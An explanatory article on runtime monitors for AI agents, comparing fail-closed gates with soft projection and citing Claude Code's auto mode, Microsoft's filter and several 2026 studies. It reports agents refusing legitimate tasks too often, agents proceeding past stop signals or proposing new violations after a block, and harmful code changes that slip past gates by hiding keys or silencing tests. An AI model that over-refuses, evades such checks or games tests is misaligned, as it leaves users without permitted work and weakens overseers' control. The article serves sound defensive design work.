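# Fail-closed gates and soft projection in runtime monitors for AI systems

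## What a monitor does when the evidence is unclear

A runtime monitor checks what a running AI system is about to do or say, and can change what happens next. Companies use monitors to catch harmful text from chatbots, and to catch harmful actions by agents (AI systems that act through tools such as email, a payment service or a command line) before they take effect. Any sensible design gives the same result when the evidence is clear, but designs differ when a score falls near the threshold, a check returns nothing, or two checks disagree.

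A fail-closed gate permits an action only when every required check passes, so a failed, missing or uncertain check blocks it. A soft design is meant to keep the work going. It may replace the doubtful action with a nearby acceptable one (called soft projection here, though the term has no standard definition in the field), or it may average several warning signals into one score and act on that score alone.

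### From proposed action to fallback

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of monitors for agents, uses the example of an assistant that sends email and moves money for a user. Under three policies, the assistant must never email personal information to anyone off an approved list, must keep each day's transfers to any one recipient within a cap, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A program can check the cap and the revocation exactly, by adding up amounts and reading a flag. But whether an email contains personal information depends on its meaning, which only a fallible classifier can judge.

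Suppose the user asks this assistant to pay a plumber's invoice and email the plumber the details for Thursday's visit. The assistant produces a proposed action, which is a named tool with its arguments filled in, such as a transfer of $1,400 to a certain account. The monitor then gathers signals. It looks up the recipient on the approved list, adds the amount to the day's total, and runs one classifier for personal information and perhaps another for planted instructions in the messages the assistant has read. It uses these signals to reach a decision, which in Ray's model is to allow the action, block it, or substitute a different one. The intervention carries out that decision before the payment becomes irreversible. If the monitor refuses the action, the fallback is what happens next, which could be a retry, a weaker model, a human reviewer, a backup controller or a full stop.

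The same sequence can run at several places in one system. Microsoft's AI platform offers checks at four of them: the user's prompt, the tool call an agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs this whole sequence in its auto mode. Fixed rules written by the user or an administrator settle some proposed actions at once. Read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder go ahead. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, the classifier, which approves or blocks it. After a block, Claude receives a reason, usually the name of the rule the action violated, and may look for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. In an unattended run where no one can be asked for approval, the blocked action does not run and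 Claude carries on with the rest.

The fallback deserves as much attention as the decision, because a refusal changes what the agent proposes next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until the first block, when one stops safely and the other proposes another violation. No amount of data gathered without the gate would reveal this difference. Ray also ran a small agent on 389 test tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions, once with a gate and once without. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. Ray interprets those 5 as evidence that refusals had led the agent to take different, worse actions.

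### Three kinds of unclear evidence

The most familiar kind of unclear evidence is a borderline score. A classifier returns a number, the designer sets a threshold, and the monitor treats any score at or above it as a violation. If the assistant's email to the plumber includes the code for the garden gate, the classifier for personal information might return 0.48 against a threshold of 0.50. The email passes, though a score of 0.51, which is almost the same evidence, would have stopped it. Designers often let customers choose the threshold. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the October 2024 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, describes a filter that sorts text into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. Filtering from medium upwards lets through low-severity text that the strictest setting blocks.

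When a check is missing, the monitor has no number to compare. The service that holds the day's transfer total may time out, so the monitor has the figure for the plumber's payment, $1,400, but not the total already sent to the same account that day. The check may crash or return a result in a format the monitor can't read. It may also run correctly but lack a fact it needs. Anthropic gives the example of a command to delete everything in a folder identified only by a variable, when nothing in the classifier's input gives that variable a value.

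Checks can also contradict each other even when they all work correctly. The plumber is on the approved list and the payment is under the cap, but the account number came from an email flagged by the classifier for planted instructions. Two checks pass and one fails, none of them narrowly, so the monitor needs a rule for combining the results. Deployed systems often use a ranking. In auto mode, for example, the default rules allow Claude to push code to the repository it is working in. But if the user has written "don't push" earlier in the conversation, the classifier blocks the push, even if Claude judges that the user's condition has been met.

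The terms fail-closed and fail-open describe how a monitor responds to a particular doubt, so the same monitor can be both. Fail-open means letting the action through when a check is missing, broken or uncertain. Microsoft's filter refused a prompt with an error when the prompt reached the filtered severity, but let the request through when the filter itself was down. Auto mode's response also varies with the doubt, as the table shows. The subagent in the table's third row is a helper to which Claude delegates part of a task.

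| Monitor | What is unclear | What happens | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's filter, October 2024 | The filter is down or too slow | The request completes without filtering | Open |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The server that reviews actions gives no verdict on one of them | Claude Code denies the action | Closed |
| Auto mode | The classifier is unavailable to review a subagent's finished work | The subagent's report arrives with a note to verify the work | Open |
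| Auto mode | A forced delete points at a variable with no visible value | The classifier blocks until the user or the command gives the exact path | Closed |
| Auto mode | Nothing establishes whether a repository is public | The classifier does not block on that alone and applies its other rules | Open |

Some of these differences seem reasonable. An unreviewed delete may permanently destroy files. A subagent's report describes work already done, and each of the subagent's actions went through the same sequence of rules and classifier as Claude's own, so withholding the report would protect less than blocking the delete and would waste the work. Failing open is harder to justify on safety grounds for Microsoft's filter, because the text it let through had no earlier review, but doing so kept customers' applications running during an outage.

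### Door locks and valves

Terms such as "fail-closed" are older than AI and come from hardware that loses power. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), guidance from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines a fail-safe system as one that reaches and stays in a safe state after a component loses the energy that drives it. The definition doesn't specify the safe state, which for a door could be open or closed.

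In *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, Greene defines a fail-safe electric lock as one that unlocks when the power goes off, and a fail-secure lock as one that stays locked. The terms describe access from outside; with most products, people inside can leave either way. Stairwell doors that must let people back in use fail-safe locks, so that someone who meets trouble on the stairs during a fire can return to a floor and find another exit. Electric strikes (powered catches in the door frame) on fire-rated doors must be fail-secure because a fire door has to stay latched. The drawback of a fail-safe lock is that anyone outside can enter during a power cut.

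The terms "fail-closed" and "fail-open" come from valves. A fail-closed valve shuts when it loses air pressure or electricity, and a fail-open valve opens. Software engineers borrowed the terms to describe whether a flow stops or continues. In their usage, a fail-secure lock is fail-closed and a fail-*safe* lock is fail-open, so "closed" doesn't always mean "safe". LANL gives the example of a heat exchanger whose contents must not get too hot. If steam heats it, the steam valve should fail closed, but if refrigerant cools it, the refrigerant valve should fail open. Both choices push the temperature down, and the designer has to know that this is the safe direction before making either.

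A system that fails in the safe direction can still cause damage. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a loss of instrument air in some nuclear reactors opens the valves of the emergency shutdown system, and the control rods drift into the core. This is the safe direction for the rods to move, but the drift can distort the power distribution and possibly damage fuel.

The label "fail-open" or "fail-closed" also covers only the failures its designer had in mind. *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes an accident at a chemical reactor with a fail-open cooling valve. A mechanical linkage broke and the valve stayed shut, while the control screen showed a fully open signal. The operator could not find the fault in seven minutes, and the emergency system dumped the reactor's contents into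 a containment pit, causing a release to the environment but no injuries. The "fail-open" label described what the valve would do if it lost air or power, and it had lost neither.

For the email and payments assistant, failing closed usually looks safe because a delayed payment can go out tomorrow. In Ray's model, blocking is always safe because each policy forbids something, and an assistant that does nothing violates none of them. The model doesn't cover duties to act, such as Ray's example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. No gate that acts before execution can enforce this rule, because it cannot take back a payment once made, and blocking the payment in advance would also block users who were going to confirm it. A gate that closes when in doubt can likewise stop someone from paying rent due tonight or warning a bank about a theft.

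### The two errors

A monitor commits a miss, or false negative, when it allows a harmful action or output, and a false block, or false positive, when it stops an acceptable one. Letting the assistant send $1,400 to a thief's account is a miss, and stopping it from paying the real plumber is a false block. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's introduction to the feature, warns users that the classifier may allow some risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous and may occasionally block harmless ones.

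The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor allows, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. A monitor with a low false-block rate can still produce many false blocks if nearly all the actions it checks are acceptable. The monitor's operating point is the pair of rates at a chosen threshold.

When a check crashes, the gate's default determines which error is possible. A gate that fails closed falsely blocks every acceptable action that arrives during the outage, and one that fails open misses every harmful one. Correcting an action can cause a loss without a false block. If the monitor needlessly shortens a harmless email, it hasn't blocked anything, but the user doesn't get the email she asked for. Ray counts this as a loss by measuring lost utility as the probability that the gate *alters* an acceptable action, whether by blocking it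 or by changing it.

### Correcting the action and averaging the signals

Projection and averaging both count as soft, but projection changes the action, while averaging changes the evidence before the monitor decides. If the cap is $1,000 and the assistant proposes a payment of $1,400, a projecting monitor sends $1,000. If an email contains an account number, the monitor deletes the number and sends the rest. For averaging, suppose the approved-list check and the cap check each return a risk of 0, and the classifier for planted instructions returns 0.9. The average is 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the monitor sends the payment unaltered.

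A monitor can average its signals and refuse outright when the average is high, or it can check each signal separately and correct the action if a check fails. Averaging signals and correcting actions are therefore separate choices, and an argument for or against one does not automatically apply to the other.

Most importantly, the choice between refusing and correcting an action affects what people can see. A refusal stops the work, and someone notices. When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, Anthropic's software notifies the user and adds the action to a list from which the user can approve it. If the classifier's response is unreadable, the software blocks the action without notifying the user or listing it, but the task is still missing a step, which the user can investigate.

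A correction leaves no such gap. If the request for $1,400 came from an instruction that a thief had planted in an email, the projecting monitor trims the payment to the cap, the thief receives $1,000, and the record shows a successful transfer within policy. LANL describes a similar failure in an industrial temperature loop. The sensor's signal fades slowly, and the controller treats this as a falling temperature and adds heat to compensate. The process grows hotter with no indication that anything is abnormal. An alarm for low signals catches only an abrupt loss, so LANL recommends a second alarm circuit connected directly to the sensor. For the assistant, the equivalent would be to notify the user, outside the assistant's own reply, each time the monitor changes an amount or deletes a line.

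## How a fail-closed gate decides

A fail-closed gate either lets an action through exactly as the assistant proposed it or holds it back. It never changes the action, for example by reducing a payment or deleting a line from an email. The designer therefore has to specify the condition for letting an action through and what happens when an action doesn't meet it.

### The permission rule

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, gives the condition as a formula. Each required check g returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, or ⊥ for unknown, which includes a check that never ran. A separate part of the software, the transition policy, chooses the next step, δ. The gate permits the action when

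Permit = [δ = act] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

is true. A square bracket is true when the statement inside it holds, and ∧ means "and".

Because ⊥ does not equal 1, a single unknown check makes the whole expression false, just as a failed check would. Changing each [g = 1] to [g ≠ 0] would make the gate fail-open. The two gates would give different results only when some check is unknown and none has failed.

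The formula also blocks any payment with a failed check, even if the transition policy wrongly selects the option to act. A designer cannot drop a check without explanation, because a check that does not apply counts as a pass only if the current version of the policy records why. Risk scores may influence the route an action takes, such as which component handles it, but unlike in a weighted sum, no score can make up for a failed or unknown check.

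In the example of the plumber's $1,400 invoice, the cap is $2,000 a day, the user can approve payments above it, and the policy allows two repair attempts per payment. The plumber is on the approved list and the classifier finds no planted instructions, so those checks return 1. The service that holds the day's total times out, so the cap check returns ⊥. Nothing suggests that the payment is wrong, but the gate cannot permit it. The policy chooses *retry*, which uses up one attempt. The service times out again, so the policy chooses *switch*, which moves the lookup to a backup copy of the ledger. The backup shows that $900 has already gone to the plumber today. The payment would bring the total to $2,300, so the cap check returns 0.

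Once both attempts are used up, only *escalate*, *defer* and *stop* remain. The policy escalates by asking the user for approval. Asking alone does not clear the failed check; in Zabolotnii's scheme, a qualified person must resolve the failure or take responsibility on the record for the action. If the user is on a plane and cannot answer before the deadline, the policy defers and holds the payment, because silence never counts as approval. If the user refuses, the policy stops and abandons the payment.

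The formula still applies if the user approves the payment. Zabolotnii defines the boundary check to pass when the policy allows the action or a required review has approved it, so the cap check now returns 1. The gate then runs every check again before the money moves. The approval covers only the version of the payment that the user saw, so it lapses if the assistant changes the account number afterwards, but not if the user goes offline.

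These conditions require the gate to remember earlier steps. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short test sequences, each with its correct outcome, and ran several versions of the rule on them. The full version matched all 18. A version that used only the current value of each check matched 12, one that kept approvals valid after the context or policy changed matched 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available matched 16. Because Zabolotnii wrote both the rule and the sequences, the counts illustrate what the memory is for but are weak evidence of how often a deployed gate would need it.

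A fail-closed gate can still let through harmful changes that its checks miss. Zabolotnii tested a gate that checks a coding agent's file changes, using cases that an OpenAI model wrote without seeing the gate's code. The gate let through 16 of the 62 harmful changes that its checks were supposed to catch. Seven hid passwords or keys in places the scanner missed, such as connection addresses, and eight silenced a test suite in ways the test guard did not recognise. Failing closed did not block these changes because no check returned a fail or an unknown.

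### Doubt and breakdown

Statisticians let classifiers decline to classify a case long before anyone built monitors for agents. Ray traces this *reject option* to a decision rule that Chow published in 1970. Chow's rule is a Bayes rule, meaning that it picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

Let p be the probability that the plumber's payment is a fraud. Allowing it costs $1,400 × p on average. Blocking it costs $50 × (1 − p) on average, if delaying a genuine payment leads to a $50 late fee. Asking the user costs $5 of her time either way, assuming she always judges correctly. Asking is the cheapest option when p is between about 0.4% (5 ÷ 1,400) and 90% (1 − 5 ÷ 50). This range is wide and lopsided because a stolen payment costs far more than a late one. If asking cost more than $50, it would never be the cheapest option, because blocking would always cost less.

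Later work on *selective classification* studies the trade-off between coverage (the share of cases the classifier answers) and risk (its error rate on those cases). A classifier that abstains on its least certain cases gives up coverage to reduce risk. This works only to the extent that the classifier is less certain on the cases it would get wrong, because it still answers cases where it is confident but mistaken.

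A designer can build such a band into a gate by giving a check two thresholds. Suppose the check for personal information passes scores below 0.30, fails scores of 0.70 or more, and returns ⊥ in between. The email with the garden-gate code, which scored 0.48 and passed under a single threshold of 0.50, now waits for someone to look at it. The gate still has a sharp edge, now at 0.30, so an email that scores 0.29 still passes.

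A crashed check also returns ⊥, but a crash gives no information about the email. A borderline score does, and abstentions based on such scores fall on the emails that are hardest to judge. Blocking on a crash stops easy and hard emails alike until the service recovers, whatever the thresholds. Running a crashed check again may work, but running the same classifier on the same text will usually return much the same score, so a doubtful email needs new evidence or a human reviewer. The gate therefore has to record why a check returned ⊥ so that the policy can choose between retrying and escalating.

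*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate that fails closed when something breaks down but allows some doubtful calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used interface between agents and their tools. The gate checks MCP tool calls from inside the core of an experimental operating system, where the agent cannot switch it off. It checks each call's format, the agent's permissions and the agent's call rate, then filters for known attack phrases. A language model then judges whether the call is dangerous, and a final check applies twelve fixed principles.

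If the judging model is unavailable, the gateway denies every tool call, even a harmless request to read a file, until the model recovers. When the model is working and labels a call dangerous, the gateway denies the call only if the model's confidence exceeds 0.90. Between 0.70 and 0.90, it logs a warning and sends the call on to the twelve principles, which can still deny it. A call that the model rates as dangerous with confidence 0.85 can therefore go ahead.

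Son chose the middle band to reduce false blocks, and acknowledges that denying everything above 0.70 would catch more dangerous calls but also block more harmless ones. Son's results also give some support for strictness during outages. On 101 calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full gateway missed 7 of 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. With the judging model removed, the remaining layers missed 27 of the 37. A gateway that failed open during an outage would rely on those layers alone. The test is small and Son also designed the gateway, but the gap is large.

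Son's fail-closed guarantee applies when the model is unavailable, but it doesn't catch a well-formed answer that is wrong. In one of Son's examples, a command renamed every file in a web server's folder so that the files became hidden. The model judged the command harmless, and the gateway let it through.

### After a refusal

After a gate refuses a request, it needs a rule for handling the next one. Suppose the assistant may not request a payment without the user's approval, but requests one without it at 9:00. At 9:10, it repeats the request with approval.

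*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) shows how a correct monitor can lead a gate to refuse both requests. A monitor that tracks attempts enters a violated state at 9:00 and stays there, because blocking the payment does not undo the attempt. If the gate refuses whenever this monitor reports a violation, it refuses the 9:10 request and every later one. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and points out that it is not evidence that the later requests are unsafe. A *recoverable* gate instead checks whether the pending request is permissible given the relevant history, such as approvals and completed payments. It refuses the 9:00 request and permits the 9:10 one, while the audit log keeps a record of the first attempt.

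Resetting a fail-stop monitor after every refusal may not produce the same behaviour, because a reset can erase history that later decisions depend on. If the user revokes the assistant's access at noon and the gate refuses a payment at 12:05, a reset could erase the revocation along with the violation, and the gate would then allow an identical payment at 12:06.

Fail-stop gates make more sense when the attempt itself suggests that something is wrong with the agent. A recoverable gate lets a compromised agent try again after each refusal, and its checks are fallible. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and an agent that learns why it was refused may improve. Limits such as Zabolotnii's retry budget, or the pause in Claude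 Code's auto mode after repeated blocks, reduce the risk without shutting the agent down at its first error. Ferrando suggests confining a fail-stop monitor to one task, which the system then deliberately aborts.

Ferrando also proves that blocking prevents harm under four conditions. Every action with an effect must pass through the gate. The system must decide on and carry out actions one at a time, so that each decision uses the true record of completed actions. The gate must reject every unsafe candidate action. A rejection or a failure of the gate must stop the action. In the proof, the record starts empty, which is safe, and it stays safe because a blocked action leaves it unchanged and an action that goes through has already passed a correct check against it.

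Ordinary engineering can break these conditions. If the assistant proposes two $1,200 transfers at once and the gate checks both against a day's total of zero, each is under the $2,000 cap, but together they exceed it. Son's gateway does not yet meet the condition that every action passes through it. Son lists six system calls, including ones that store data and send messages, that can still reach resources unchecked.

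### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray proves a more general result about what gates can do. By Ray's definition, a gate enforces a rule if it lets no violation through and never blocks or alters anything in a sequence of actions that obeys the rule. A gate that refuses everything meets only the first condition.

According to the theorem, a gate can enforce a rule if and only if every violation becomes evident at a definite step and the gate has enough memory to recognise that step. The payment cap and the revocation rule both meet these conditions. The gate can detect a breach of the payment cap at the transfer that takes the total over the limit, using only a running total. It can detect a breach of the revocation rule at the first message sent after the revocation, using only a single flag.

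One direction of the proof is simple, because the gate can follow the rule step by step and block any action that would break it. For the other direction, suppose a sequence of actions can break a rule without any single step breaking it. After each step, the sequence could still continue in a way that obeys the rule. A gate that never disturbs obedient sequences would therefore have to permit every step, and so would allow the complete violation.

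The duty to act mentioned earlier, "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", is a rule of this kind. Suppose the assistant pays the plumber on Monday and no confirmation has arrived by Friday. The rule isn't broken yet, because a confirmation on Saturday or any later day would still satisfy it. A gate that permits Monday's payment can therefore never catch a violation, but blocking the payment would also stop users who were going to confirm.

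A theoretical device called an edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment in a buffer and releasing it once the confirmation arrives. This wouldn't work if the confirmation were a receipt the plumber sends only after the money arrives. A designer who has only a gate could instead forbid the assistant to make a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. The gate can then detect a violation at the second payment, and at most one payment can remain unconfirmed.

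The theorem assumes that the checks are always right. The rule against emailing personal information to strangers relies on a fallible classifier, so the guarantee for that rule holds only when the classifier is right.

The gate also has to receive the relevant facts. Ferrando shows that if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with the same input can get both right. For example, if the gate's input records that the user approved a payment but not which invoice she approved, the gate can't distinguish an approval for the plumber from one for the electrician. Refusing both payments is safe, but it blocks the one she approved. Removing even routine events from the input can cause errors. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events, leaving some events out can make an old approval look recent.

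Letting the gate substitute a different action does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce, according to Ray, but a safe substitution can save some of the work that a plain refusal would lose.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

An agent that reliably stopped by itself when the evidence turned bad would have less need for an external gate. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. In 97 pairs, the agent encounters that detail only while working: a tool it needs keeps failing, two sources contradict each other, or a record carries a warning such as a legal hold.

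These 97 pairs produced 1,637 usable runs in which the agent should have stopped. The agent stopped in 62.6% of them. In 27.6%, the trigger appeared in a tool's output and the agent proceeded anyway; this share ranged from 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 38.1% for MiniMax M2.5. In another 8.6% the trigger never appeared, and in 1.2% the agent acted before it could have appeared.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as mostly a failure of compliance rather than awareness. That may be too strong, because a model doesn't necessarily take into account all the text in its input. The distinction matters less for designing a monitor, because in more than a quarter of the runs, any check that read the same output would already have had the information that should have stopped the agent.

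A gate might not have stopped all of those runs, because the experiment compared agents and did not test gates. Some of the tasks asked only for a report, so "proceeding" meant delivering the report without a warning, and there was no payment or deletion to block. A gate would also have to recognise the trigger. Failed tools are easy to recognise, and the researchers located the failures automatically from the execution log. To locate contradictions and warnings, they used another language model and told it what the trigger was, but a working gate would have to find the trigger without that help. The 27.6% comes from tasks built so that the agent should stop, so it is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

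Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, changing the agent's instructions, on three models across the whole benchmark. A strict instruction to check the request and refuse if anything was wrong raised Gemini 3 Flash's success on the tasks it should decline from 44.0% to 75.1%, but also raised its wrongful abstentions on legitimate tasks from 5.4% to 11.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious. Its success on the tasks it should decline rose from 79.0% to 92.9%, but its wrongful abstentions more than doubled, from 18.8% to 40.7%.

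An external gate is most clearly justified where a program can verify that the agent took a required step. In the 8.6% of runs where the trigger never appeared, a monitor that only read the agent's inputs would have had no grounds to block the action. A fail-closed gate could check that the agent had done the relevant lookup. If the agent tried to delete a record without looking for a legal hold, the check would return ⊥ and the gate would block the deletion until the agent had looked.

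## How soft projection corrects an action or output

Soft projection changes a doubtful action instead of holding it back. It comes from control engineering, where an action is a list of numbers, such as motor speeds, and "the nearest acceptable action" has an exact meaning.

### The closest permitted action

In the simplest case, the action is one number with an upper and a lower limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on safety filters for aircraft and other machines, describes two ways to enforce such limits. If a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, *hard clamping* turns a command of 3 into 1 and leaves a command of 0.5 alone. *Smooth clamping* passes every command through a curve that flattens out near the limits. One such curve, the hyperbolic tangent, turns 3 into about 0.995 and 0.5 into about 0.46. A smooth curve suits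 calculations that need a slope at every point, but it alters commands that were already acceptable.

When an action consists of two numbers, the designer also has to decide what "nearest" means. For example, suppose a small robot steers by running its two wheels at different speeds, and its forward speed is the average of the two. The controller outputs 3 metres per second for the left wheel and 1 for the right, written (3, 1). Because people are nearby, the robot's forward speed is limited to 1 metre per second, so the wheel speeds can sum to at most 2. The controller's speeds sum to 4.

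Projection chooses the permitted pair (x, y) that makes the squared distance from the request,

(x − 3)² + (y − 1)², subject to x + y ≤ 2,

as small as possible. The shortest route from a point to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, which here means taking the same amount off both numbers. Taking 1 off each gives (2, 0), and the sum is exactly 2.

The robot turns at the same rate because its wheel speeds still differ by 2, but it moves forward at half the speed. It therefore follows a curve twice as tight, pivoting around its stationary right wheel. Halving both speeds, to (1.5, 0.5), would have kept it on its original path, but that pair is slightly farther from the request (1.58 against 1.41), so projection does not return it. A designer who wants to preserve the path has to measure distance differently.

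Safety limits usually concern where a machine ends up rather than which command it receives. Engineers connect the two with a *control barrier function*, h, which measures the remaining safety margin and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter permits only commands that keep h from falling faster than a set limit, which shrinks to zero as h does. Suppose h is a drone's distance from a wall in metres, and the drone may approach at no more than 0.5 × h metres per second. Its maximum approach speed is then 5 metres per second at 10 metres, 1 metre per second at 2 metres, and zero at the wall. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one requested, so a request that is already permitted goes through unchanged.

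### A penalty in place of the limit

A softer version drops the limit and charges for exceeding it. For the robot, the filter now minimises

(x − 3)² + (y − 1)² + w × (excess)²,

where the excess is the amount by which x + y goes over 2, and the weight w sets how much the excess costs. With w = 1, the result is about (2.33, 0.33). The speeds sum to 2.67, so the robot still exceeds the limit by 0.67. With w = 10, the excess falls to about 0.10.

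No finite weight removes the excess completely. In this example the excess is 2 ÷ (1 + 2w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. A squared penalty is almost flat close to the limit, so removing the last bit of excess would increase the distance term by more than it would reduce the penalty. Penalizing the excess itself instead of its square gives exactly (2, 0) here for any weight of 2 or more. The designer still has to know that the weight is large enough, whereas a hard limit has no weight to set.

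Penalties are popular because they are easy to compute and always produce an answer, even if it is only approximate. But a monitor that uses them cannot guarantee that its output is in the safe set unless it checks the corrected action against the original limit before releasing it.

### Switching to a backup

A *switching filter* predicts the machine's state one step after the requested command. If that state is in the safe set, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a command from a backup controller that engineers have already verified, rather than looking for the closest safe action.

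Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A gate that could only permit or block commands would not have saved him, because blocking them would have left the jet in its dive.

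Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, compared switching with projection, which they call optimisation. They simulated a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another from 9.85 kilometres away. Its speed limit fell as it got closer, from about 4.3 metres per second at one kilometre to 0.2 at contact, with a separate limit of 10 metres per second along each axis. The main controller was aggressive and did not account for these limits.

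The researchers built each kind of filter in two versions. An *explicit* filter uses a formula for the safe set, while an *implicit* filter instead simulates what a backup controller would do over the next five seconds. In this test, the backup controller steered the craft to a parking orbit where it could stay indefinitely without using fuel.

| Filter | Behaviour near the limit | Relative computing time |
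|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Holds the craft exactly at the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit optimisation | Steps in early and never touches the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | Flips rapidly between main and backup controllers ("chattering") | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimisation | Looks the same as explicit optimisation | 13.33 |

All four filters kept the craft safe. With an explicit safe set, projection took more than three times as long to compute as switching, but with an implicit one it took only about 18% longer. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where processing power is scarce. For physical tests and real operations, they prefer projection, which interferes less with the main controller and handles several limits at once better.

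The backup may have contributed as much to the chattering as switching itself did. The explicit switching filter did not chatter, and it used a different backup that was in effect already a correction, a command calculated to put the craft exactly on the limit it was about to break. The behaviour in the table comes from one simulated approach per filter, all from the same starting point, while the computing times are averages over 100 simulations.

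### When the agent learns from its corrections

The spacecraft's controller was fixed, but an agent that is still learning adapts to the filter, so the ranking can change. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of keeping an agent safe during reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which the filter picked at random in the main comparison. *Projection* swaps it for the closest safe action. *Masking* lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

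The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. The researchers used five learning algorithms and trained each one ten times. All three methods used the same safe set, and the system never left it under any of them. Agents without a filter still broke the limits after their training had levelled off.

On the drone task, the harder one, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection, even though it substitutes a random safe action rather than the closest one. Krasowski and colleagues noticed two practical problems with projection. It puts the action at the edge of what is permitted, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so several bad proposals in a row can quickly exhaust the safe options. Small rounding errors at the edge can also leave the filter unable to find any permitted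 action.

Results also depended on how the agent learned from its corrections. If the agent proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the filter's corrected version, training credits the unsafe proposal with that reward, so the agent has little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Projection did much worse than replacement under this scheme. Both methods earned their highest rewards and needed their fewest interventions when the researchers deducted a fixed penalty each time the filter stepped in.

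Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable formula for it. They base this advice on only two stabilisation tasks, and they call for comparisons on more complex ones.

### Where projection breaks

Projection needs at least one permitted action to move to. The guarantee in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) explicitly requires that, at every state, some command satisfies the barrier rule for every disturbance the designer has allowed for, such as a gust of wind. Allowing for stronger gusts makes the guarantee cover more situations but leaves fewer permitted commands.

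Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't broken any rule yet, but to avoid hitting the wall it would have to brake at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary brakes manage about one. Engineers therefore distinguish *allowed* states, where the machine hasn't broken a rule, from *safe* states, where it can still avoid breaking one. A filter has to start acting while the car is still in a safe state, which at that speed means about 100 metres from the wall.

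A penalty can hide the fact that no permitted action exists. Suppose the robot on two wheels must also keep pace with a moving walkway at 1.5 metres per second, so its wheel speeds must sum to at least 3, but the sum is still limited to at most 2. Exact projection finds no solution, and a monitor can treat that as a failed check and refuse. But with a penalty of weight 10 on each rule, the filter returns speeds of about (2.27, 0.27). These sum to 2.54, which breaks both rules, and nothing in the output indicates a problem.

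Projection also depends on an accurate model of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its filter assumes that the brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The car would need 25 metres to stop, so the filter starts braking 25 metres from the wall. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration, the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. Hard projection is particularly vulnerable to such errors because it leaves corrected actions on the boundary of the safe set, with no margin. Krasowski and colleagues suggest studying projections that aim some distance inside the boundary.

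The safe set may also have a gap in the middle. Suppose an obstacle blocks every sideways position between −1 and 1. One planner proposes passing on the left, at −2, and another proposes passing on the right, at +2. Both plans are safe, but their average is 0, which hits the obstacle. Averaging safe actions is reliable only if the safe set is *convex*, meaning that every point between any two safe points is also safe.

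Projecting the average onto the true safe set would avoid the collision, but the correction would not be smooth, because −1 and 1 are equally close to 0. A reading of 0.01 sends the vehicle right and a reading of −0.01 sends it left, so a little sensor noise could make it swerve back and forth until it is too late to pass on either side. Treating everything from −2 to 2 as safe simplifies the problem but has a worse outcome, because the filter then accepts 0 and allows the collision. The robust solution is to choose one side and keep to it.

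### From numbers to text

A monitor can project some of the actions of the payments assistant from earlier sections, but not others. Trimming a payment of $1,400 to a cap of $1,000 at least makes sense as arithmetic, because an amount has nearby values. Account numbers are different because two that are numerically close can belong to unrelated payees. If the assistant proposes paying unapproved account 4471, the numerically closest approved account might be 4417, which belongs to the electrician. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable measure of distance may not exist for actions chosen from a list.

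Sentences have the same problem. Removing "not" from a sentence changes one word and reverses its meaning, while two sentences with no words in common can give the same dangerous instructions.

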